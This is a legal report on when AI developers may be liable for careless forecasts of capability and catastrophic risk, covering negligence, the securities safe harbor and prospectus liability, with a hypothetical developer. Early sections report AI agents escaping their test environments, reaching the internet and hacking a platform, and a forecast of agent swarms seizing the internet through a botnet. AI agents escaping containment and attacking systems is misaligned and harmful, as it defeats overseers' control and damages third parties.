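# Legal liability for negligent forecasts of AI capability and risk

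## What AI developers predict, and what makes a prediction a legal matter

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy writers call them frontier developers, and statutes identify them by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. Frontier developers tell the public when they predict models will gain new abilities, how likely a disaster is, why a given model is safe enough to release, and what the company will do next. Investors rely on these predictions when they buy shares, as do customers when they connect models to their own systems and legislators when they draft bills. Some of these predictions will be badly wrong, and people will lose money or be injured as a result.

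No single body of law determines whether the forecaster must then pay damages. Judges have adapted several older ones to companies that projected their profits, engineers who vouched for a structure and agencies that rated bonds. Each requires a different kind of fault and has different rules on who can sue. AI developers are unusual forecasters because they know more about their subject than almost anyone outside. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies "have the greatest expertise on how to use those models". Courts generally expect people with special knowledge to use it, so a developer's careless forecast is harder to excuse than a columnist's.

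### Four kinds of prediction

A capability forecast predicts what AI models will be able to do, and by when. Amodei made a prominent one in September 2026, after an accident at a rival, OpenAI. According to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their closed environments inside OpenAI that July, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI found out days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a swarm of agents with the same bad behavior and greater ability could have done catastrophic damage. He wrote that capabilities were rising so fast that he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet (a network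 of hijacked computers), causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Holding Amodei to this forecast would be hard because its exact content is unclear. It covers March to September 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether it is right. It concerns what a swarm could do, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. It also has no stated probability. The wording changed as the warning spread. Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, reported that the danger would arise without a slowdown, which would excuse the forecast if the industry did slow down. Ma (2026) gave the vaguest version in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, writing that the two agree something terrifying could happen within months, without naming an event that anyone could check.

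Capability forecasts can be promising as well as alarming. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of hype. An investor might complain that a forecast overstated what models would do, while a person harmed by a model would more likely complain that the forecast understated what models could do and that the developer therefore left out a safeguard.

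A probability of catastrophe is the starkest form of risk forecast, which is a prediction of how likely a harm is or how large it would be. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported in October that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, though the estimate may be older. Her article was about Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to the public before first selling shares, and the prospectus also warned of existential risk. As Nolan reports it, the estimate covers a wide range and has no end date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of dice, because the size of the risk depends on what developers choose to do. If so, a developer that forecasts the risk from its own models is partly forecasting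 its own conduct, unlike a weather forecaster. This matters for liability because the developer can hardly blame the outcome entirely on events outside its control.

Safety-case claims concern a particular model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four components: objectives that define "safe enough"; arguments that the system meets them; evidence for those arguments, such as test results and outside reviews; and a scope that sets the conditions under which all this holds. The developer has to persuade the reader, who should otherwise presume the system unsafe. The method developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was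 enough. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Their illustrative safety case for an AI model sets the limit of acceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They argue that the model is too weak to cause such an event, even after a year of expected improvement in how users prompt it and build software around it. If improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The safety claim about today's model therefore depends on a capability forecast and loses its support if the forecast is wrong.

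Anthropic published a document of this general kind, a redacted risk report, in August 2026, and Amodei cites it among the company's efforts to inform the public. Because the report is redacted, outsiders can test only part of its reasoning. Most safety claims about a particular product are much cruder. OpenAI claimed age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists those ratings among the things that state officials now attack as a façade of safety.

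Business projections, such as those about revenue, costs, launches and share sales, are the kind of prediction most familiar to lawyers. In a September 2026 interview reported by Choe, OpenAI's chief executive said the company would wait until 2027 to start selling its stock to the public while it focused on safety. A statement of a plan like this can be false when the company makes it, if the company does not intend to follow the plan, or it can be sincere even though the company never carries the plan out.

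All four kinds contain forward-looking statements, which are about the future rather than present or past fact. They usually contain statements of fact too. For example, "Our testers could not get the model to design a pathogen" is a statement of fact that documents can confirm or contradict, while "The model will therefore cause no epidemic" is a prediction. A complainant will usually challenge the factual statement first.

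### An invented developer

The rest of this report uses forecasts by an imaginary company, Larkfield, because real forecasts are too hedged to show clearly how the legal rules work. Larkfield is a frontier developer that releases a model and publishes a safety case for it. In the safety case, it estimates a 0.1% chance per year that the model causes a loss above $1 billion. Larkfield also predicts that its next model will stay below a dangerous-capability threshold for 12 months. Such a threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, above which the developer has promised extra safeguards.

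After 12 months, tests can show whether the next model crossed the threshold, but probably no test will ever settle whether the 0.1% figure was right. The figure still matters, because a 0.1% annual chance of losing at least $1 billion is an expected loss of at least $1 million a year, and the people who bear that loss may have no dealings with Larkfield.

### Wrong, careless, reckless, dishonest

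Larkfield could suffer the billion-dollar loss in the first year even if its forecast of a 0.1% yearly chance was correct. If twenty developers each published that figure, each was exactly right, and their risks were independent, the probability that at least one of them would suffer such a loss within ten years would be about 18%. That developer's forecast would look bad despite being correct. A careless forecaster can also avoid a loss by luck. If the true yearly chance were 5%, fifty times what Larkfield published, the year would still pass without a loss 19 times out of 20.

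Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. A weather service can demonstrate it over thousands of days, but a company with one model and one catastrophe has too few outcomes to do so. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and a court has to look at whether the forecaster had a reasonable basis for the number. A prediction has a reasonable basis if the evidence and method behind it were good enough that a careful forecaster could have made the same prediction on the same day.

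Liability also depends on the forecaster's state of mind, even when the published number is the same. If Larkfield's own analysts had put the chance at 2% and management published 0.1% anyway, management lied, and the lie is fraud if someone relied on it and lost money. If management published a comforting number knowing that nobody had done the analysis, it was reckless. US securities fraud requires either an intent to deceive or recklessness, a state of mind lawyers call scienter. Negligence requires neither. If Larkfield's staff reached the 0.1% by skipping an attack that any competent tester would have tried, they failed to take reasonable care, even if they sincerely believed the number.

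Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the traditional examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. They think strict liability could conceivably cover frontier AI too, but note that courts are hesitant to extend it to new activities. Some states also apply strict or partly strict rules to defective products. Where strict liability applies, the quality of Larkfield's forecast hardly matters, because the company is liable for the harm its model caused whatever the forecast was.

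### The four elements of negligence

Most of the legal difficulty concerns forecasters who are honest but careless. A person who sues for negligence must prove all four of duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed care to this plaintiff. In American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that this rule already covers frontier developers, without a new statute. The duty is narrower for other kinds of harm, and it may not exist for someone who read a forecast and lost only money. Developers contest duty even where people have died. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University,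 arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. To decide whether care was reasonable, judges and juries draw on precedent and expert opinion, and van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If every other developer hires outside testers before it publishes a risk figure and Larkfield does not, a court could treat the omission as evidence of breach.

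A forecast injures nobody until someone acts on it, which complicates causation. A reader may act on it, as when a bank sees the 0.1%, connects Larkfield's model to its payment system, and loses a large sum. Larkfield may also trust its own estimate and release the model without a safeguard it would otherwise have built. The victim then need not have heard of the safety case, and the lawsuit is about the release, with the forecast as evidence. Either way, the plaintiff must connect the developer's carelessness to the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The criminal's intervention can also break the chain of causation if the developer could not have foreseen it.

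Damage means actual loss. However sloppy Larkfield's analysis was, nobody can sue the company for negligence if nobody was harmed. A court also cannot make a company pay more than it has, so the threat of damages is a much weaker deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the company several times over. The most alarming risk forecasts concern disasters of that size.

### Who might complain

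Four groups have reason to object to a careless forecast, and each has its own way into court.

| Who complains | The complaint | Main legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | The forecast led them to pay too much for shares | Securities law |
| Customers | They relied on the forecast when they bought or used a model | Negligent misrepresentation; professional negligence; consumer-protection law |
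| Regulators | The developer misled the public, or kept risk information from it | Consumer-protection law; frontier-AI statutes such as California's SB 53 |
| Injured strangers | A model that the developer judged safe harmed them | Negligence; sometimes strict liability |

Negligent misrepresentation, in the second row, means carelessly giving false information that another person justifiably relies on, losing money as a result. Professional negligence is a claim against an expert whose work falls below the standard of their profession, and AI forecasting may not count as a profession in this sense.

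Several of these groups are already in court, though seldom over forecasts. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix summarize it, is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They also say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. That pledge was a statement about the future, so these suits are closer than most to being about careless prediction. Injured people and their families form a larger group, and they complain mainly about what a chatbot did. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 such suits in early September, after 30 new ones were filed over a school massacre at Tumbler Ridge.

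One suit that does not fit the table was filed in November, when four nonprofit organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes their aim as blocking further development of frontier AI. They want an injunction, a court order to act or to stop acting. A judge could grant or refuse one without deciding whether a company had made a negligent forecast.

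As of early December 2026, no court is known to have held an AI developer liable for a negligent forecast of capability or risk. This offers developers only limited comfort, because the families' cases against OpenAI were still undecided on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Other disputes end without a ruling. The chatbot company Character.AI had settled by June, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years or even decades. Some of the forecasts also concern dates that have not yet arrived, such as the period Amodei named, which begins in March 2027.

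## The securities safe harbor for forward-looking statements

Congress has created a safe harbor that protects companies from investors who sue over failed predictions. A company that meets the safe harbor's conditions owes investors nothing for a forecast that turned out wrong, however much they lost by trusting it, even if they prove that the forecaster was careless.

### From discouragement to protection

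For decades the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) discouraged companies from putting projections in their filings because its officials feared that ordinary investors would trust the numbers too much. The SEC reversed course in the 1970s and adopted Rule 175 in 1979. The rule, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), protects a projection unless someone shows that the company made it without a reasonable basis or disclosed it in bad faith.

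Rule 175 comes close to a negligence standard because an honest forecaster who never gathered adequate evidence loses its protection. An investor who sues for fraud must still prove the other elements of the claim. The rule covers only filed documents, annual reports to shareholders and statements that repeat what is in them, so a chief executive's predictions in an interview or an essay usually fall outside it.

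Congress went further in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In *Asher, Brian v. Baxter Int'l Inc* (2004), Judge Easterbrook described the result as a compromise. Some legislators wanted no new protection, while others wanted to extend Rule 175 to press releases and spoken remarks, keeping the reasonable-basis condition and requiring no warnings. The text that passed relies on warnings instead of a reasonable-basis condition, so a company can qualify without having done competent work on its forecast. Projections have since become routine in press releases and earnings calls (Venable, *Forward-Looking Statements*, 2024), and shareholder suits over projections that prove wrong have become routine too.

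### The 1995 test

If the company is eligible, a judge applying the provision in the U.S. Code can work through three questions.

1. **Is the statement forward-looking?** The statute has a closed list: projections of revenue, earnings and other financial items; management's plans and objectives, including those for products; statements of future economic performance; the assumptions behind any of these; and outside reviewers' reports on them. The SEC can add to the list.
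2. **Did the company identify the statement as forward-looking and attach meaningful cautionary language?** The warnings must name important factors that could make results differ materially from the forecast. If they do, the company wins. It also wins if the statement was immaterial, meaning that it would not have mattered to a reasonable investor.
3. **If the warnings fall short, can the investors prove actual knowledge?** They must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. When the speaker is a company, an executive officer who made or approved the statement must have known. Otherwise the company wins.

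A company that gives a forecast orally can meet the safe harbor's requirement for cautionary language by saying that actual results may differ and referring listeners to a document that contains the full warnings. The safe harbor creates no duty to update an outdated forecast.

Much of what AI developers predict is not obviously on the closed list. The list covers a revenue projection and a plan to release a model next spring. Larkfield's 0.1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss is harder to classify, since it is neither a plan nor a projection of the company's finances, although Larkfield might use it as an assumption behind one. Amodei's warning about a botnet that takes over the internet fits the list even less well, because it concerns the abilities of AI in general. A developer whose prediction is not on the list loses the safe harbor but keeps the ordinary defenses to a fraud suit.

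### Why carelessness is not enough

Those defenses already defeat a claim of negligence. Investors usually sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibit deception in the purchase or sale of securities. They must prove scienter, and not every kind of recklessness qualifies. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbors, requires "deliberate" recklessness, which *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) defines as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care".

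Investors also have to show this early. Their complaint must contain specific facts that support an inference of guilt at least as strong as any innocent explanation. They usually have to find those facts without discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's internal documents, because a company can ask the judge to dismiss the case before discovery begins.

For a forward-looking statement, the safe harbor raises the required state of mind from recklessness to actual knowledge. The SEC argued in a brief discussed in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), which FindLaw reproduces, that anyone who makes a forecast implies that they believe it, have a reasonable basis for it, and know of no undisclosed facts that seriously undermine it. A forecast is misleading if the speaker knows that any of these is untrue. An executive who publishes a number knowing that nobody has done the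 analysis therefore has actual knowledge, but one who wrongly assumes that somebody competent did it does not, even if asking the staff would have revealed the truth.

The safe harbor can help protect even a company that makes a careless forecast. In February 2024, the ride-hailing company Lyft published a profit-margin forecast that was ten times the intended figure because of an extra zero. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, an investor sued on behalf of everyone who bought shares between 4:05 and 4:51 that afternoon, while the company was correcting the error. A federal court in California dismissed the suit, in part because the mistaken figure was a forecast within the safe harbor.

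### Boilerplate warnings

Most disputes are about whether a warning was meaningful. Baxter International, which makes medical products, predicted in November 2001 that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" the following year. In July 2002 it reported disappointing results, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Baxter had warned of more than a dozen risks, including interest rates, competition and trouble with particular dialysis products. Investors complained that it had omitted problems inside the company, such as a division that had missed its internal budgets for years and a sterility failure that cost more than $10 million.

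The trial judge dismissed the case, but Easterbrook and two colleagues revived it. They agreed that a company does not have to predict what will go wrong, and that Baxter's warnings were more than boilerplate because they mentioned its own products. But a company must disclose the principal risks it faces when it makes the forecast, and nobody could tell without discovery whether Baxter had done so. Baxter had also left its warnings unchanged after closing plants and losing products to the sterility failure. The ruling worried companies because it let investors demand documents to test a warning. About two years later, a defense lawyer at Paul Weiss wrote that fears for the safe harbor had not come true.

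Easterbrook also held that the Act does not require companies to publish probabilities. He thought Baxter would have helped investors by giving a range, such as growth between 8% and 18%, and the chance of landing near either end. But detailed disclosures can help a company's rivals, and companies would stop forecasting if the law required too much detail. Some uncertainties, such as whether Congress will change a program, are also hard to express as probabilities. An AI developer that writes "we expect" and lists the main risks therefore gets the same protection as one that publishes a calibrated estimate.

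American Express also won, although its warning to investors was weaker than Baxter's. In the first quarter of 2001 it lost $182 million on risky bonds. In May its president asked how bad the problem was, and a colleague replied that they did not know enough to give even a range. Later that month, on May 15, the company told investors that it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower". In July it announced a further $826 million loss, including the cost of selling some of the bonds.

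American Express had warned that the market for such bonds might deteriorate and cause more losses. The judges in *Slayton* (FindLaw) found this too vague, close to saying that the company would lose money if its investments lost money. The wording had also stayed the same since at least January, while the danger grew. The warning therefore did not protect American Express, but the investors still lost because they failed to establish actual knowledge, a question the judges called close. The judges thought it at least as plausible that the executives knew losses were coming, did not know how large, and sincerely believed they would be smaller than before. The president was reportedly "stunned" when he saw the new estimate, which counted in the executives' favor.

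The same judges asked Congress to settle a harder question, whether a company can rely on its warnings if they leave out a major risk it knew about. Congress has not amended the provision since 1995. It is clearer that a company cannot protect itself by warning that something might happen when it already has. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Roman and Janvier, 2026) discusses a 2015 appeals ruling to that effect. Under that ruling, a developer whose agents have escaped from a test environment could not rely on a warning that agents might escape.

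### Sentences that mix fact and prediction

The safe harbor does not protect factual statements that a forecaster offers to support a prediction. Quality Systems sold record-keeping software to doctors. In 2011 and 2012 its executives predicted that earnings per share would grow by 20% or more, citing a healthy "pipeline" of expected sales. In February 2012 the chief executive told investors that the pipeline had grown every quarter for three years. Later that month he sold 87% of his shares. Former employees said internal reports had shown sales slowing. In July the company announced that quarterly earnings per share had fallen 19%, and its stock lost about a third of its value.

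Judge Fletcher (2017), in *In re Quality Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation*, allowed the investors' suit to go ahead. Like five other federal appeals courts, the Ninth Circuit held that attaching a prediction to a statement about the present does not bring the factual part into the safe harbor. It went further, holding that when a forecast rests on a false statement of fact, hardly any warning is adequate unless it admits the falsehood. Executives who knew the statement was false also knew the forecast built on it was misleading. Two forecasts that the executives had made without stating any supporting facts kept their protection.

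King and colleagues, who defend companies, call this the strictest approach in the country. Other courts split the sentence and still protect the prediction. The difference matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, where Fletcher's ruling binds the federal trial courts. A safety case is especially exposed there because a false claim about the tests could also remove the conclusion's protection.

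### Who and what the safe harbor leaves out

The safe harbor covers companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and the people who speak for them. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta qualify. OpenAI does not qualify, and it has put off selling shares to the public until 2027. Anthropic was still private when Amodei published his botnet forecast. Many of the best-known AI predictions therefore came from companies that had no statutory protection for those predictions.

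Even a reporting company gets no protection for some statements. The main exclusions in the U.S. Code are for:

- forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public;
- forecasts made in connection with a tender offer, which is a public bid for a company's shares;
- anything in the formal financial statements;
- offerings by blank-check companies, which raise money before they have a business;
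- companies that, in the previous three years, came under a court or agency order for securities fraud or had certain criminal convictions.

The safe harbor's exclusion for companies subject to an earlier fraud order came up in the litigation over Tesla's self-driving technology. Tesla had settled an SEC case brought under a rule about companies' internal controls. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, reports that the trial court did not count this settlement as a fraud order, so Tesla kept its protection. The appeals court decided the case on other grounds and did not rule on this question.

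A company is not automatically liable when its forecast falls outside the statutory safe harbor. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must still prove scienter. Courts have also developed a doctrine similar to the safe harbor, called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can defeat a claim that a forecast was misleading. A company selling its first shares faces greater exposure under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which does not require proof of scienter.

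The safe harbor also applies only to private suits under the securities statutes, so it does not protect companies from SEC cases. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the agency can prove some violations in the sale of securities by showing negligence alone. An SEC case is therefore one of the few ways a careless forecast could lead to a penalty under securities law. Rule 175, however, has no exception for SEC cases, so a company could still defend a forecast made in a filed document by showing good faith and a reasonable basis. The safe harbor also does not block suits under other laws by customers, injured people or state officials.

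### What investors have sued over

*AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the economic consultancy CRA, counts 87 securities class actions with AI-related claims between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026. (In a class action, a few investors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.) The yearly number fell from 14 in 2021 to 9 in 2023, then rose to 23 in 2024 before slipping to 21 in 2025. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) uses a narrower definition of AI-related and finds 7 cases in 2023 and 15 in 2024.

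In 67 of the 87 suits, investors alleged that a company had misrepresented demand for its AI products, their performance or its ability to make money from them. In 37, they alleged "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do or how much AI it uses. A suit can fall into several categories, and many include complaints unrelated to AI. None of CRA's eight categories covers predictions of dangerous capabilities or catastrophe.

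Early rulings favored companies. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examines all nine decisions on motions to dismiss in AI-related suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and reports that the company won at least a partial dismissal in every one. Nine decisions are few, however, and investors were allowed to pursue their remaining claims in some of the cases. Settlements can also be large. *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026) reports that Snap agreed to pay $65 million to settle a suit over an advertising tool.

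Many of the statements that judges threw out were puffery, the legal term for praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Puffery is immaterial, so it cannot support a fraud claim, whether it is about the present or the future. Jacobsen and Liu write that the trial judge in the Tesla case treated "superhuman" as puffery, but not a claim that the cars' safety "bears out in the statistics", because statistics can be checked. GigaCloud, an e-commerce company, escaped liability for general boasts about its technology. It had to defend its claim to use complex AI software in its logistics, because former employees said the work relied on manual calculations and about 100 IT staff.

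In a suit against General Motors over its Cruise self-driving cars, the judge dismissed claims about the phrase "fully driverless" but not those about "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering standard with a similar meaning. Pao and colleagues conclude from this ruling that technical terms increase a company's risk, because judges hesitate to rule on them without evidence. Law360 gives another, compatible reason for the dismissal: the companies had told investors that "driverless" meant only that nobody sat behind the wheel, and that remote operators were involved. Under either explanation, a developer that promises "industry-leading safety" takes less risk under securities law than one that names a threshold and a test.

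### Musk's self-driving timelines

*Lamontagne v. Tesla* is the closest precedent for a capability forecast. Investors sued over statements that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made between 2019 and 2023 about the safety and capabilities of the company's self-driving technology and when it would drive without human help. The trial judge dismissed the suit on September 30, 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to support a suit, or not false when Musk made them.

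The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 2025 without relying on the safe harbor. It held that the investors had failed to show falsity or scienter. At least four of the eight statements about timing were opinions, and nothing in the complaint showed that Musk had not honestly believed them. Tesla had told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" and had never told them his schedule was impossible. Its repeated warnings that the technology was complex and still changing also made fraud less likely. Musk had sold a large share of his available stock, but the judges noted that he needed cash to buy Twitter.

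The appeals court refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). Its decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. Still, AI developers often forecast by extending a trend, and the ruling suggests that investors will struggle to prove that an honest but poor extrapolation is fraud. The judges did not have to decide whether a careful engineer would have expected the trend to continue.

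Rulings in early 2026 followed the same pattern. Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues found in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* that suits survived only when investors identified a specific, checkable statement about present conditions and had internal facts from the same period that contradicted it.

The SEC has also concentrated on claims about the present. Its first AI-washing cases, in 2024, were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had advertised uses of AI that they did not have. In 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, whose drive-through ordering system needed human help with most orders despite the company's claims. None of these cases required a judgment about whether anyone had forecast badly. Pao and colleagues report that the agency's examiners made companies' descriptions of their AI capabilities a priority for 2026.

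### Larkfield's 12-month prediction

Suppose Larkfield is already publicly traded and announces that its next model will stay below the dangerous-capability threshold for 12 months. The model crosses the threshold after five months. Larkfield has to delay the release while it builds the extra safeguards it promised, the share price falls, and investors sue.

The plaintiffs would first argue that the prediction is not on the statute's list of forward-looking statements, because it concerns what a technology will do rather than what anyone plans to do. Larkfield would reply that it stated an objective for a product, or an assumption behind its revenue projections. The Tesla trial judge treated projected launch dates as forward-looking, which helps Larkfield, but a launch date is more clearly a company's own plan than a capability level is.

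If Larkfield wins that argument, the court would next examine its warnings. "AI progress is unpredictable" would be boilerplate. Larkfield would do better to explain that the forecast assumes users will get no more out of the model than they did out of the last one, and that a new prompting technique or better software tools could push the model over the threshold. If its testers found such a technique, Larkfield would also need to revise the warning before repeating the forecast. If the forecast came with no false statement of fact, the result would depend on the warning and on what Larkfield's executives knew.

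| What the executives knew | Vague warning | Specific, current warning |
|---|---|---|
| They believed the forecast and did not know that testers had skipped an obvious attack | Larkfield wins | Larkfield wins |
| They knew that nobody had done the analysis | Investors can win | Larkfield probably wins |
| They had read a memo predicting that the model would cross the threshold within six months | Investors can win | Unsettled if the warning left out the risk in the memo |

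Larkfield wins if its forecast was merely negligent (top row), even if its warning was useless. More surprisingly, adequate warnings (right-hand column) can protect a forecast that the executives knew had no basis, because the case ends before anyone asks what they believed. Larkfield would lose the statute's protection if it made the same forecast in the prospectus for its initial public offering.

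## The prospectus: predictions made when shares are first sold to the public

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement with the SEC, the main part of which is the prospectus given to buyers. Forecasts in these documents fall outside the 1995 safe harbor, and the company is liable for misstatements in them however careful it was. Anthropic took on this liability in November 2026. On November 20, it announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

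### Liability without fault

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that the SEC's rules required or that readers needed so that the rest would not mislead them. Buyers do not have to prove scienter or negligence, and most do not have to show that they read the document. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

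Buyers can also sue the directors, the senior officers who sign the document and the underwriters (the banks that bring the shares to market). These defendants have a due diligence defense if they prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the document was accurate. In effect, this is a negligence test in which the defendant carries the burden of proof. The classic ruling, *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), involved a builder of bowling alleys that had overstated its orders. The judge rejected the defense of directors and underwriters who had accepted management's answers without checking the contracts and minutes, including a director who had joined the board only a month before the sale.

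Anthropic's offering had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a capability forecast in the document proved misleading, each bank would have to show what it had done to check the forecast, and few bankers can evaluate an AI model. Underwriters may rely more on a passage that a named expert prepared or certified. But an expert who consents to being named, as the expert must, becomes liable for that passage, so an outside AI evaluator would have good reason to refuse.

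Some of the disclosures that the SEC requires are forecasts. A company has to describe the trends and uncertainties that its managers know about and that are reasonably likely to affect its results. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors suing for fraud under Rule 10b-5 cannot rely on a company's silence about such a trend unless that silence makes another statement misleading. Section 11 has no such limit. Larkfield's managers might know, for example, that its next model will probably cross the dangerous-capability threshold and that the extra safeguards would delay the launch by months. If the prospectus omits this, buyers can sue without identifying a statement that the omission made misleading.

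The fact must still be material to investors, and a risk to the public may not be. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size relative to the company. If Larkfield publishes a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss when its analysts' figure is 2%, it has understated the expected loss by $19 million a year. Shareholders in a company worth hundreds of billions might not care about that amount, but they would care more if the loss could run far above $1 billion or if discovery of the error would drive away customers. Similarly, Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic counted AI's risks to its shareholders but left out the risks its products pose to everyone else.

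### When an opinion misleads

Companies usually phrase forecasts as opinions, with words such as "we believe" or "we expect". The leading case on opinions in a registration statement is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in a 2005 share offering that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued, alleging that the company had taken kickbacks, and investors argued that the opinion had been untrue.

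Justice Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the idea that an honest opinion becomes an untrue statement of fact when events prove it wrong. Investors therefore have to show more than a failed prediction, and she identified three things that would be enough.

Investors can challenge a forecast in a prospectus by showing that the speaker did not believe it. "We believe" is a factual claim about the speaker's state of mind, so an insincere forecast is a false statement.

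Investors can show that the opinion contained a false fact. Justice Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its televisions have the highest resolution on the market because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If competitors also have the technology, the statement is false even if the company sincerely believed it.

Or they can show that the company left out facts about the basis of its opinion, and that a reasonable investor would have assumed otherwise. Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer. The belief is sincere and the statement contains no false fact, but investors reading a formal filing expect someone qualified to have looked into the matter.

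Larkfield could fail in any of these ways if its prospectus stated a belief that its next model would stay below the threshold for 12 months. The statement would be false if the executives privately expected the model to cross the threshold in six months, or if Larkfield cited outside testing that never took place. Even sincere executives could be liable on the omission ground if their testers had skipped an obvious attack. The 1995 safe harbor would protect them, but they could lose under Section 11 because investors would reasonably assume that the company had tested its model competently.

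This is as close as securities law comes to making a company pay for a careless forecast. The buyers don't have to prove that anyone was dishonest. Their case depends on what the forecaster investigated and what it knew, which a court also considers in a negligence case when deciding whether a forecast had a reasonable basis. But Section 11 punishes a failure to disclose, so Larkfield could safely make the same careless forecast if it added that its testing had been cursory, though it might then sell fewer shares.

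Justice Scalia agreed that the case should go back to the lower courts but objected to this part of the reasoning. He thought an opinion implies only that the speaker considers its basis adequate. If judges can ask what basis investors would have expected, he warned, people disappointed by an opinion can always attack the research behind it. Kagan answered that investors must identify particular facts about the inquiry the company made or failed to make, which she called "no small task". A company also need not disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's hesitation about a contract that six senior lawyers approved.

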